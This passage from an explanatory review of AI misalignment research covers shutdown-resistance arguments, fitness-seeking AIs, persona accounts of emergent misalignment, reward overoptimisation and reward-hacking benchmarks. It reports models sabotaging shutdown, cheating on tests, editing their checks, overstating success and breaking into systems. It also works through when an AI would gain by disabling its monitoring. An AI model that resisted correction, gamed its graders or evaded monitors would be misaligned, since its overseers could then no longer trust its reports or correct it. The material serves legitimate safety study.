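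One of Thorstad's objections replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states and the room has three, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 97% of arrangements. By the earlier reasoning, most agents should want to go there, and developers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would regard Dreamland's states as much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do, and the original result gives little reason to expect them to resist shutdown.

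The shuffling is also doubtful. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers gives someone who prefers to rob her, and adding blackmail and murder to the list gives many more arrangements that favour crime. None of this makes Thorstad more likely to commit a crime, because upbringing doesn't distribute values at random, and neither does training.

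In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replies to the 2024 version of this criticism with a more general model, in which an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Suppose one position offers everything that another does and also allows some improvement in every direction. Then almost any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose the first, and will accept at least a small risk to reach it. Survival typically fits this description, because an agent that survives can usually do nothing and get the same result as if it had died.

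Tarsney also shows where such predictions fail. In a case with ten possible outcomes, one position might let an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another might let it raise any one outcome to 25%, leaving the others at about 8% each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers the first position, because the second leaves at least an 8% risk of it. An agent that only wants to bring about one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 25% chance instead of 11%. Neither position is more powerful for every goal. Tarsney concludes that the prediction is most reliable for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which would be attractive for almost any goal. It may be of little use for agents in a world where many others can stop them and seeking power requires large sacrifices.

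This reply restores the link between power and a wide range of goals, but it still assumes that the agent's goals are random, and Tarsney doesn't claim that real agents' goals will be. Clark avoids the assumption by starting from one particular goal. If that goal takes time to achieve, an early shutdown sets it back, whatever other goals the agent might have had. The inequality for the barn painter works in the same way, so neither Dreamland nor the shuffling objection affects it. But Clark concedes that the argument establishes only an incentive and doesn't predict what the agent will do, because the incentive may be weak, so Thorstad's point about the bank stands. The fifth step should be that an agent with a lasting unintended goal will have a reason to oppose correction. Whether it acts on that reason depends on what else it values and how much it stands to gain.

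### Agents that are cheap to satisfy

Some unintended goals would take very little to satisfy. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes "fitness-seekers", AIs that want to do well in training and evaluation. A fitness-seeker might want high reward on its present task, or want developers to keep using it. Redwood contrasts these AIs with the classic "schemer", whose copies share an ambition that requires controlling all the world's resources.

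A reward-seeker pursues only a high score on its current task. Its copies don't share a goal, so one would report another if that earned it reward. It also can't wait years for an opportunity, so it tends to misbehave early, when developers can still notice. Redwood makes a partial exception for AIs that want to be the ones doing future work, because they have more reason to hide misbehaviour.

Developers might therefore find out what the AI wants and offer to give it nearly all of that as long as it appears to cooperate. This raises C in the inequality. Suppose an AI expects a reward of 0.4 out of 1 for honest work on a hard task, 1 if it successfully disables the monitoring and cheats, and 0 if it fails. Cheating has the higher expected reward if its chance of success is above 40%. If developers guarantee the AI 0.95 for cooperating, that threshold rises to 95%. The AI also has to believe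 them. If it thinks there is only an 80% chance that they will keep their promise, the threshold falls to 76%.

Redwood hopes that such an AI might also do better work, because any wish it has to help would no longer compete with its wish for a high score. But it might instead become less useful if it also has an ambitious goal, because that goal could have more influence over what it does once its easily satisfied wants are met.

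A fitness-seeker can do serious harm even without ambitious goals. It works hard only on what somebody might check, so it may produce safety research that looks excellent but is worthless. Research that makes AI more capable is easier to test, so it could advance faster than safety research. The AI is easy to satisfy, which also makes it easy for a person or a power-seeking AI to bribe. One copy may also acquire an ambitious goal while working, and could then spread it to other copies through shared memory or messages.

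Developers could make matters worse by training against all the misbehaviour they notice. Redwood warns that this favours AIs that misbehave more carefully or wait before misbehaving. The deal also fails if an AI is capable enough. An AI that is 99% sure it could take control can expect more from trying than from accepting a promised 0.95, even if it only wants a high score.

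## The view that habits, roles and unclear instructions explain the misbehaviour

Some researchers doubt that training an AI with scores makes it want high scores, as Redwood's fitness-seekers do. They think much of the misbehaviour seen so far can be explained without an unintended goal. A model may be repeating actions that earned reward in training, playing a character it learned from text, or trying to follow conflicting instructions.

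### What reward does to an agent

Alexander Turner, who helped prove the power-seeking theorems, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. Someone who enjoys a pizza with friends becomes more likely to think "the pizza shop is nearby" on another evening, and to go in. If they weren't thinking about reward at the time, the pizza can't strengthen thoughts about reward.

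Turner also imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press makes the robot better at spotting rubbish and more inclined to pick it up. The robot may later work out that the button controls its training, but the trainer has never reinforced a wish for button presses, so the robot has no reason to seize the button. Pressing it would also teach the robot to press buttons instead of collecting rubbish, which it would want to avoid if it cares about collecting rubbish.

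Turner argues that selecting agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that want it, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as agents that seek reward. Some theorems guarantee that a learner will end up maximising reward, but they assume that it explores every option. Turner points out that if these theorems applied to people, everyone would end up addicted to drugs.

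This is a good argument against assuming that trained agents want reward, but it doesn't rule out other learned surrogates. Turner expects the robot to care about putting rubbish away, or about something else that was correlated with reward. As he has since accepted, the argument is also weaker for language models. Their pretraining text discusses reward, so they may already have thoughts about reward that later training with rewards can strengthen.

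### One act, two explanations

A habit can produce a score-raising trick without any goal. Suppose a robot has to clear litter from a room, and a camera gives it 1 point if the floor looks clean. It can carry the litter to the bin, which usually takes too long, or push it under a rug. It pushes with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ʷ),

where w is the only number that training adjusts. After each push, a standard training rule adds αr(1 − p) to w, where r is the reward and α sets the size of the adjustments. If α = 1 and w starts at 0, the robot pushes half the time. One successful push raises this to 62%, and a second raises it to 71%. The reward affects how w changes, but the finished robot contains only w, and nothing in it represents points or the camera.

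Another robot might predict what the camera will see and do whatever makes the floor look clean. It would also push the litter under the rug and get the same score. The two robots would behave differently only if something in the room changed.

| Change | Robot with the habit | Robot that wants the floor to look clean to the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Someone removes the rug | Pushes the litter to the usual spot | Hides the litter behind the sofa |
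| The camera can see under the rug | Pushes the litter under the rug | Carries the litter to the bin |
| Someone switches the camera off | Pushes the litter under the rug | Leaves the litter where it is |

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) makes the same point about advanced AI, in which patterns tied to particular contexts can earn as much reward as a desire for reward. *Stated values, revealed habits* recommends thinking of a model's tendencies as habits, because describing them as preferences or values can mislead. This is a sensible default until someone has run tests like those in the table. For instance, the agent that kept collecting shields may only have had a habit of moving towards any shield in view.

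### Characters learned from text

Habits don't easily explain why training a model to give bad answers on one subject can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on wrong answers about car maintenance. When they asked the fine-tuned model for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank. They think the training strengthened a type of character the model had already learned from text.

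*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), written for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out this idea more fully. To predict the next line of a story, a model has to keep track of what each character knows and wants. It therefore learns to simulate many characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant, who answers users. Each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like.

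This might take very little evidence. Suppose a model gives a 98% chance that the Assistant is a careful helper and a 2% chance that it is malicious. A careful helper would give a certain piece of bad advice 1% of the time, and a malicious Assistant would give it 50% of the time. One example of this advice multiplies the odds of malice by 50, which raises its probability from 2% to about 51%. A second example raises it to 98%. But if the user asked for bad advice, both characters would be about equally likely to give it, so the example would barely change the odds. This could explain why models trained on insecure code don't become broadly malicious if the prompts explicitly request insecure code. Marks and colleagues think the claim that all later training works by this kind of updating is probably too strong.

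Wang and colleagues looked for the characters inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into features. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training, then found the ten that most strongly controlled misbehaviour. The strongest, the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and turning it down suppressed misbehaviour in the retrained versions. Some reasoning models mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

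The change was also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then removed almost all its misbehaviour on their main test by training it on 120 examples of secure code. This is more consistent with the model switching between existing characters than with it slowly building a new goal.

Features found in a model that already misbehaves might be a result of the misbehaviour rather than its cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting the persona structure before any narrow training. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models. Turning up a single feature made well-behaved models misbehave up to 62% of the time. The team searched a million web documents for the origin of these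 features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Marks and colleagues give another example. They wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, which mentioned not revealing its "secret goal", and the model then wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Paperclip-making is a stock example from writing about AI takeover, and they find it extremely implausible that Claude's later training would have encouraged this goal.

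The role account can also explain behaviour that the instrumental argument doesn't predict. An AI that plays a resentful character might sabotage its developer out of spite, even if this gains it nothing. In a University of California study, models acted to protect other models from shutdown. According to Fortune (2026), they may have been copying the way people protect one another in human writing.

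But a character can have goals. An AI playing an ambitious villain may resist correction for the same reasons as the barn painter. In such cases, the role account gives a different origin for the surrogate goal, but the AI still has that goal.

The Assistant may not account for everything a model does. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 finish a user's message that promised it a maths problem if a coin came up heads and a very harmful task if it came up tails. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, although these were the user's words and not the Assistant's. Over many versions of this test, the model before post-training typically gave both results about equal probability. Marks and colleagues also consider a model that has learned to switch between characters to keep users engaged, and so would pursue engagement even if none of its characters cared about it. They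 expect that much more post-training could make such goals more likely, but had seen no sign of this by early 2026.

### Conflicting instructions

In 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut down their machine. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even after being told to allow the shutdown. Many people took this as a sign that models want to survive.

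Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) describes a similar experiment on the company's own Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version.

| Version | Gemini complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance that it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that this takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| Also told that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
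| Original instructions, but shutdown comes only after the maths task | 100% |

The researchers counted any other action as a failure to comply, including harmless ones such as handing in the answers early. In the second version, whenever the model failed, it reasoned that it had to finish its task or at least save its progress. In 89% of these failures, it also considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The clearer instructions also worked on o3 and another OpenAI model, with no resistance in 500 runs. Palisade's attempt at clearer wording reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it, and the DeepMind team found that wording less effective than theirs.

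The team concluded that the models were confused about which instruction came first. A commenter objected that a model that avoids shutdown in order to finish its task follows the same logic that makes survival an instrumental goal. On this reading, the model gives more weight to explicit instructions. One of the researchers replied that the model had a reason to stay on only because of this particular task, and that this differs from a general tendency to preserve itself.

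Both views are partly right. A strong drive to survive should have appeared when the model learned that it would be wiped, so the experiment is good evidence against one. But simple confusion doesn't explain the failures in the second version, because the model had been told to comply and still put its maths first. People had assigned the goal in this experiment and could change the priorities with a sentence, which they couldn't count on doing with a goal that came from training. Rare failures also remain possible even after perfect scores over 1,000 runs.

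### Tests that separate the explanations

The explanations predict different things about when misbehaviour will appear and what will stop it.

| Test | Habit | Role | Unclear instructions | Surrogate goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new setting | Appears where the familiar cues do | Spreads to unrelated tasks that suit the character | Appears where instructions conflict | Appears where it serves the goal, by new methods if necessary |
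| A new belief about what the grader rewards | No change | No change unless the belief suggests a different character | No change if the user's wishes are clear | Changes if the goal is the grader's approval |
| Clearer instructions | Little change unless the wording was a cue | Changes if the wording suggests a different character | Disappears | Persists unless obeying serves the goal |

The most direct test for reward-seeking is to change what a model believes about its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports large effects from doing this in some versions of o3. Making the instructions clearer is a weaker test, because a reward-seeker will also obey a clear instruction if it expects the grader to reward obedience.

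Another test is whether a model still misbehaves when doing so would achieve nothing. A goal-directed agent should stop, while a model acting from habit or playing a role could continue. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) varied this and 11 other factors across 11 scenarios and 23 models. Six of the 12, such as a threat to replace the model, were "strategic", meaning that they should matter to an agent pursuing its own ends. The other six included the scenario's date and instructions about how to behave. Each group accounted for about half of the variation that the factors explained.

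Whether the action would work had only a small effect on misbehaviour, which suggests that consequences didn't strongly drive the models. But the clues about whether it would work were often subtler than those about threats and conflicts, so the models may have missed them. Stating a goal for the model, or a conflict between its goals and the humans' goals, had larger effects. When one of these factors made a clear difference, it increased misbehaviour in 92% of cases.

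UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary from the government institute where Järviniemi works, presents these results as evidence that such behaviour partly reflects genuine misalignment. The paper itself is more cautious, with good reason. In one scenario, recent Claude models almost always sent an email the user had requested unless their goals conflicted with the user's. But when they didn't send it, they often asked the user for clarification, which is reasonable. The researchers also had to change the scenarios until misbehaviour appeared, because the first versions produced almost none.

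Changing only one detail of a scenario can also mislead researchers. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues studied a model that discovered, while improving a funding pitch, that the company's main client was using its product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model warned investors in 65% of runs. Moving the story to Sweden reduced the warnings only after the researchers had removed several other reasons for concern, so changing the country alone would have wrongly suggested that it was irrelevant. The researchers also traced one model's deception to a tendency to stay consistent with earlier behaviour they had written for it, which is closer to playing a role than to pursuing a hidden goal.

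### How habits can become goals

Even if habits explain much of what models do now, training may turn them into something more like goals. The litter robot's habit is useful only in rooms with rugs. If the robot has to clean a thousand different rooms, it could learn a separate trick for each kind, or it could learn to predict what the camera will see. A reward in any room can strengthen the prediction method, while only rooms with rugs strengthen the rug habit. *Physics of RL* studies this competition in a simple mathematical model, in which reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is varied enough.

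Agents can also learn to plan without anyone building it in. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained simulated animals with no built-in planner to find food and survive in unfamiliar arenas. The animals learned to remember patches of food and plan ahead. Language models that train on longer tasks may likewise rely more on reasoning about consequences. Järviniemi and colleagues found no clear overall trend of this kind as models became more capable, though more capable models did seem more sensitive to conflicts between their goals and people's.

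Turner's own argument relies on planning. The rubbish robot leaves the reward button alone because it foresees that pressing the button would change its goals. A robot that can foresee this also has a reason to stop its trainer from using the button to give it different goals, as the researcher Quintin Pope notes in a footnote to Turner's essay.

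## Whether harder optimisation makes the intended result worse

Researchers can measure how the quality of a model's work changes as developers optimise it harder for a proxy, without knowing whether the model has learned a goal or only a set of habits. This is expensive, because someone has to judge the true quality of many answers at each level of optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a large AI grader instead of people. The grader had 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and they treated its scores as the true quality of the answers. It chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they used most of these choices to train smaller graders with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model to score well with a small grader and tracked the large grader's scores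 for its answers.

### The curve that rises and falls

Gao and colleagues measured optimisation pressure by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting model. The true score R, counted from the starting model's average, followed a different curve for each method of optimisation:

R = d(α − βd) when the small grader picks the best of n answers,

R = d(α − β log d) when reinforcement learning trains the model.

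Roughly, α reflects how fast the true score rises at first, and β reflects how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back down. The researchers fitted both numbers separately for each method.

For the best-of-n curve with α = 1 and β = 0.1, the slope is 1 − 0.2d, so the true score rises until d = 5, where the gain is 2.5. The gain falls to 1.6 at d = 8 and to zero at d = 10, beyond which the model does worse than it did before optimisation. These values make the arithmetic easy, but reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers to each question, because the divergence d² for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. With β = 0.25, the peak moves to d = 2, which takes about 150 answers.

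The reinforcement learning curve falls more gradually. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, it peaks at d = 2.7 and returns to zero at d = 7.4. In general, it reaches zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak, compared with twice the distance for best-of-n.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Among the small graders, larger ones did better, because β shrank steadily as they grew. More training data also helped, though graders trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The divergence penalty discussed earlier worked only like stopping early, since the true score at any given distance from the starting model was the same with or without it.

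Gao and colleagues found that the more capable of two language models did not exploit a grader more than the other. They optimised both models, one with 1.2 billion parameters and one with 6 billion, against the same grader. The larger model started from a better score and gained less, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance d from the starting model, and the gap between proxy and true scores was almost the same.

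Gao and colleagues warn against extrapolating their curves too far. Their models were too weak to manipulate a grader on purpose, and the curves may not hold for models that can. The experiment also used the large grader in place of people, who sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right, so it could not detect that kind of failure.

### What later measurements added

The same rise and fall appears without a separate grader. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models to summarise Reddit posts by adjusting them directly to people's choices between two summaries. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries. The models that could move furthest from their starting point did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted the results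 well, but so did a quadratic in d, which is the shape of the best-of-n curve. The data therefore support a rise and fall more firmly than they support either formula.

Here the larger models' performance declined less. The performance of a model with 1 billion parameters began to decline almost immediately, while one with 6.9 billion showed little or no decline under one of the three training methods. The smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

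How far can developers push before the peak? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the answer to the amount of data behind the proxy. In their model, the gain in true score can never exceed

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the divergence from the starting model, M is the number of comparisons that trained the grader, σ is the spread of true quality among answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Further optimisation can still help while K is smaller than the logarithm. Once K exceeds it, the comparisons contain too little information about which answers are best, and optimising harder mostly exploits the grader's mistakes. Because the limit is logarithmic, each extra unit of useful divergence requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons.

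To test this, Aouad and colleagues treated the choices of a 70-billion-parameter grader as the truth and trained small graders on M of those choices, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. The highest true score grew in line with √(log M), although log M fitted almost as well. If √(log M) is right, this 500-fold increase in data raises that score by only about 40%.

Another option is to retrain the grader as the model changes. Under Gao and colleagues' assumptions, splitting the same distance d into k stages and retraining the grader at each stage adds βd log k to the final true score. In practice, the benefit seems to diminish. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* cites experiments by Wolf and colleagues in which retraining slowed the decline but helped less each time.

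Recent training runs show the same pattern with other kinds of proxy. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a model trained on medical questions, with another model grading each answer against a checklist called a rubric. On a separate, harder set of questions, its true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its proxy score kept rising to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak.

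The intended result can start to get worse even under light optimisation. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions fell from 50% accuracy at step 15 to 33% at step 45, while d was still below 0.1. By the end of training, its accuracy had dropped by 43 percentage points, and its answers were 86 words longer and cited more sources. The early figures come from only 84 questions, but the final drop was measured on 320 and is far too large to be chance. Wahi notes that Khalaf and colleagues' analysis also allows for an immediate decline under some conditions. Performance often peaks well away from the start, but developers can't assume that it will with their own proxy.

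### How often current agents cheat

These experiments use scores from a learned grader. Many current models also train on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. The usual failure on these tasks is reward hacking, which means scoring highly by a route the designers didn't want. NIST, the US standards agency, counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood that intent. A high rate of cheating under this definition shows that a test failed to measure what it should, but is little evidence of the model's motive.

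In June 2025 METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a table of how often reward hacking occurred on a task when METR added different sentences to the instructions. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints the table.

| Addition to the instructions | Reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| A request to stick to approaches the task's author probably had in mind | 95% |
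| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to reward hack | 70% |
| A claim that the work will help Alzheimer's research, and a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

The differences between the rows may be noise. With 20 runs per row, for example, the gap between 80% and 70% would be two runs. The overall rate of cheating is more informative. If the model had merely misunderstood what its users wanted, a plain request not to cheat should have nearly stopped the cheating, as clearer instructions did in Google DeepMind's shutdown experiment. Either a habit from training or a wish for a high score would fit the table better.

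METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which covers February and March, describes equally high rates in a later model. According to Rogero, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of MirrorCode, a test of programming ability. It tried elaborate ways to extract the grading criteria from the testing software.

Both figures come from tasks on which cheating was unusually common. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) looks more broadly at eight situations in which a model could score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. In one, a customer service agent was supposed to give every customer a link for rating it, and the test was whether it left out the link more often for angry customers. In another, a sales agent could reach its quota only by recording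 an invalid sale. In a third, one of several files describing tasks was empty, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 invented a summary of an article that didn't exist. Every leading model tested cheated at least sometimes in most of the situations.

They also compared four models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. All four cheated more after training, by between 32% and 170% in relative terms. The average increase was 301% in the coding situations and 43% in the others, perhaps because much of the training had used coding tasks. This is the most direct evidence that optimisation itself raises the rate of cheating, but part of the increase arose because, before training, some of the models couldn't get far enough in the harder situations to cheat at all.

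Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models with an adjustable reasoning setting cheated more on high than on low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Telling a model not to use one particular trick worked better than METR's general requests and almost eliminated invalid sales, but developers can give such an instruction only if they already know the trick.

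*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found much lower rates, from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-R1-Zero shares its original training with DeepSeek-V3, but its developers then relied on reinforcement learning instead of example answers. DeepSeek-V3 cheated on only 0.6% of tasks, which suggests a 23-fold increase, whereas Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a 56% increase between DeepSeek-V3 and R1, another model trained from it. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size.

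The opportunity to cheat matters at least as much. In one of Thaman's tasks, a model had to search a large log file for certain records. OpenAI's o3 found a file of the grader's data and copied the answer from it. When Thaman blocked access to that file, o3 searched the log instead. Simple fixes like this cut cheating across the benchmark by 88% without reducing the models' success at the tasks.

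Some flaws are harder to remove because they lie in the data. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on building programs that predict an outcome from a table of numbers. In one task, the same devices or users appeared in both the training data and the public test, so a program could look up their past results instead of learning anything general. Such a program would fail on a hidden test with new devices or users. Across all tasks, 57.1% of runs ended in this sort of cheating.

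Adding a rule against such shortcuts lowered the cheating rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%, even though the agents' basic instructions asked only for a high public score and so arguably allowed the shortcuts. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the drop, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated slightly more with the rule than without it. Six of the seven agents had identified the shortcut or questioned the method themselves in most of their runs that both AI judges marked as cheating.

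Cheating rates on test tasks are a poor guide to everyday use because the tasks invite cheating. Rogero cites the research organisation Transluce's analysis of real coding conversations, which found that nearly 2% contained severe cases of agents overstating their success or weakening the checks on their work.

### The goblins

Sometimes a flawed proxy changes a model's behaviour without doing much harm. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how the company's models came to mention goblins and gremlins so often in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose for the chatbot, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so its responses used the word almost 80 times as often as the rest.

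OpenAI traced the cause to a reward meant to encourage a playful, nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, this reward gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem. The reward applied only when the model was told to be nerdy, yet mentions of these creatures rose in nearly the same proportion without that instruction. Developers had also reused some of the model's answers as training examples, which taught later versions to mention the creatures even more.

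OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then and had the habit too. The company therefore added an instruction to its coding tool not to mention goblins, trolls, pigeons and other creatures unless they are relevant (quoted in Willison, 2026).

A small error in the reward strengthened a figure of speech, and the habit spread beyond the situation in which it had been rewarded. This explanation doesn't require the model to have wanted goblins or approval. The habit was easy to spot because goblins are conspicuous. If a reward slightly favoured overconfident answers, overconfidence could spread in the same way, and users would have much more trouble noticing it.

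### Do more capable models cheat more?

Benchmark results conflict. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models coding problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so models could pass only by cheating, and stronger models generally cheated more. Rogero notes that Anthropic's models were an exception. In *EvilGenie* (2025), which uses ordinary programming problems, models that solved more of them generally cheated less. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) also found less of a problem in larger models. They asked agents to build 30 pieces of software, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel, and smaller models showed larger gaps between their results on visible tests of single features and their results on hidden tests that combined features.

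Part of the disagreement comes from what each benchmark counts. A weak programmer may get every feature working separately but fail to make them work together, which would produce a gap in SpecBench without any attempt to game the tests. In half of all runs in *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026), two small open models edited the program that measured their success. The paper counts any such edit as attempted tampering, so the figure doesn't show that the models planned to deceive anyone.

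Difficulty explains more of it. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that models cheat only when they are stuck, and that more capable models are better at finding a flaw to exploit.

| Model | Problems it can't solve honestly | Chance that it cheats when stuck | Cheating on this test | Cheating if every problem is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 10% | 8% | 10% |
| Middling | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
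| Strong | 10% | 90% | 9% | 90% |

As models improve, cheating rises and then falls on the ordinary test, but only rises on the impossible one. The same three models could therefore produce the results of either ImpossibleBench or EvilGenie. On a harder test where it was stuck on 80% of problems, the strong model would cheat on 72% of all problems.

Several findings support this explanation. Models that almost never cheated on Thaman's standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave recent models real bugs to fix in large programs after removing every trace of the official repairs. The models usually began honestly and searched for the missing repairs only when they got stuck. These searches were rare on easy problems and most common on the hardest. *EvilGenie* acknowledges that better models may not cheat less overall, because their cheating may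 have moved to harder tasks.

But agents also cheat when they aren't stuck. In two of the three BaitBench tasks, they could have made reasonable predictions honestly but usually took the shortcut. The chance of cheating when stuck also need not rise with ability, since training can change it. Claude models had the lowest cheating rates in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' tests, while Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest in BaitBench, at 76%. The tests involved different Claude versions and different opportunities to cheat, so a low rate on one benchmark is weak evidence about the rate on another.

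Capability is also hard to measure, because a model that gets some of its test results by cheating will look more capable than it is. NIST reports that models' scores fell by about 15% when the company Scale AI blocked a website that hosted many of the answers. In June 2026 the software company Cursor examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a coding benchmark, and Rogero reports that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution. A chart of cheating against benchmark scores can therefore slope upwards even if ability has no effect on cheating.

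The measurements support the claim that pushing harder on a fixed, flawed proxy often makes the intended result worse, but not a general law that more capable models fail more often. In Gao and colleagues' experiment the larger model was no worse, and in Rafailov and colleagues' it was better. The range of available exploits does seem to grow with capability. The boat in CoastRunners could only drive in circles, whereas Claude Opus 4.6, according to Rogero, twice worked out which benchmark it was facing, found the answers online and decoded them. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into other organisations' systems, apparently to cheat on a test. If a new model cheats a tenth as often as the old one but does a hundred times as much damage each time, the expected damage is ten times as large.

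## Whether trained models pursue the grader's approval

A cheating rate measures how often a model broke the rules to get a high score, but not whether it was pursuing the score. The model may only have been repeating a method it had learned. Good behaviour is just as hard to interpret, because the model may be aiming to do the task well or only to get a high score for it.

### Why behaviour in training cannot reveal the goal

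CoinRun is a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles and earns its reward by reaching a coin. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents kept running to the right. They could still get past the obstacles, but they often missed the coin. Højmark and colleagues cite this result as an example of right behaviour for the wrong reason, along with a 2018 program for detecting pneumonia that had learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray.

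Nobody could have discovered the problem by watching the agents in training. Let C be the hypothesis that an agent wants the coin, and R the hypothesis that it wants to reach the right-hand end. Each observation multiplies the odds of C against R by

P(behaviour | C) / P(behaviour | R).

In the training levels, both goals lead to the same behaviour, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and even a million levels don't change the odds. Suppose the coin is somewhere else, and an agent that wants the coin gets it 95% of the time, while one that wants to reach the right-hand end gets it by accident 19% of the time. Each coin collected then multiplies the odds that the agent wants the coin by 5, and three in a row multiply them by 125.

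Trainers can also use such levels to reduce the problem. If the coin appears in different places during training, always running right earns less reward than looking for the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin less often when it was placed randomly in some of the training levels.

Moving the coin during training doesn't help if the agent has learned to want reward itself, because such an agent goes to the coin wherever the trainers put it. However varied the training tasks are, a model that correctly anticipates what the grader wants will score at least as well as one that wants what the developers want. Training therefore cannot penalise the first model for its motive.

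### Reward-seeking is not reward hacking

Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. They use "grader" broadly, to include tests after training and monitors that watch a model in use.

Reward hacking is a way of getting a high score, whereas reward-seeking is a basis for choosing what to do, and neither implies the other. A programming model that has learned to mark every difficult test to be skipped is reward hacking, but it may do this only out of habit, without considering how its work is scored. A reward-seeking model with a good grader might do only honest work, like a pupil who cares only about marks but takes a well-designed exam.

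Some models mention their graders in their written reasoning. In one test, a user asked a version of o3 from late in its training for a random odd number, while a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. But written reasoning is an unreliable measure of whether a model is pursuing the grader's approval. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned about a grader in 30–32% of transcripts and aimed their final action at satisfying one in 39–42%, so they sometimes tried to satisfy the grader without mentioning it. A model can also reason about its grader and then disregard what the grader rewards.

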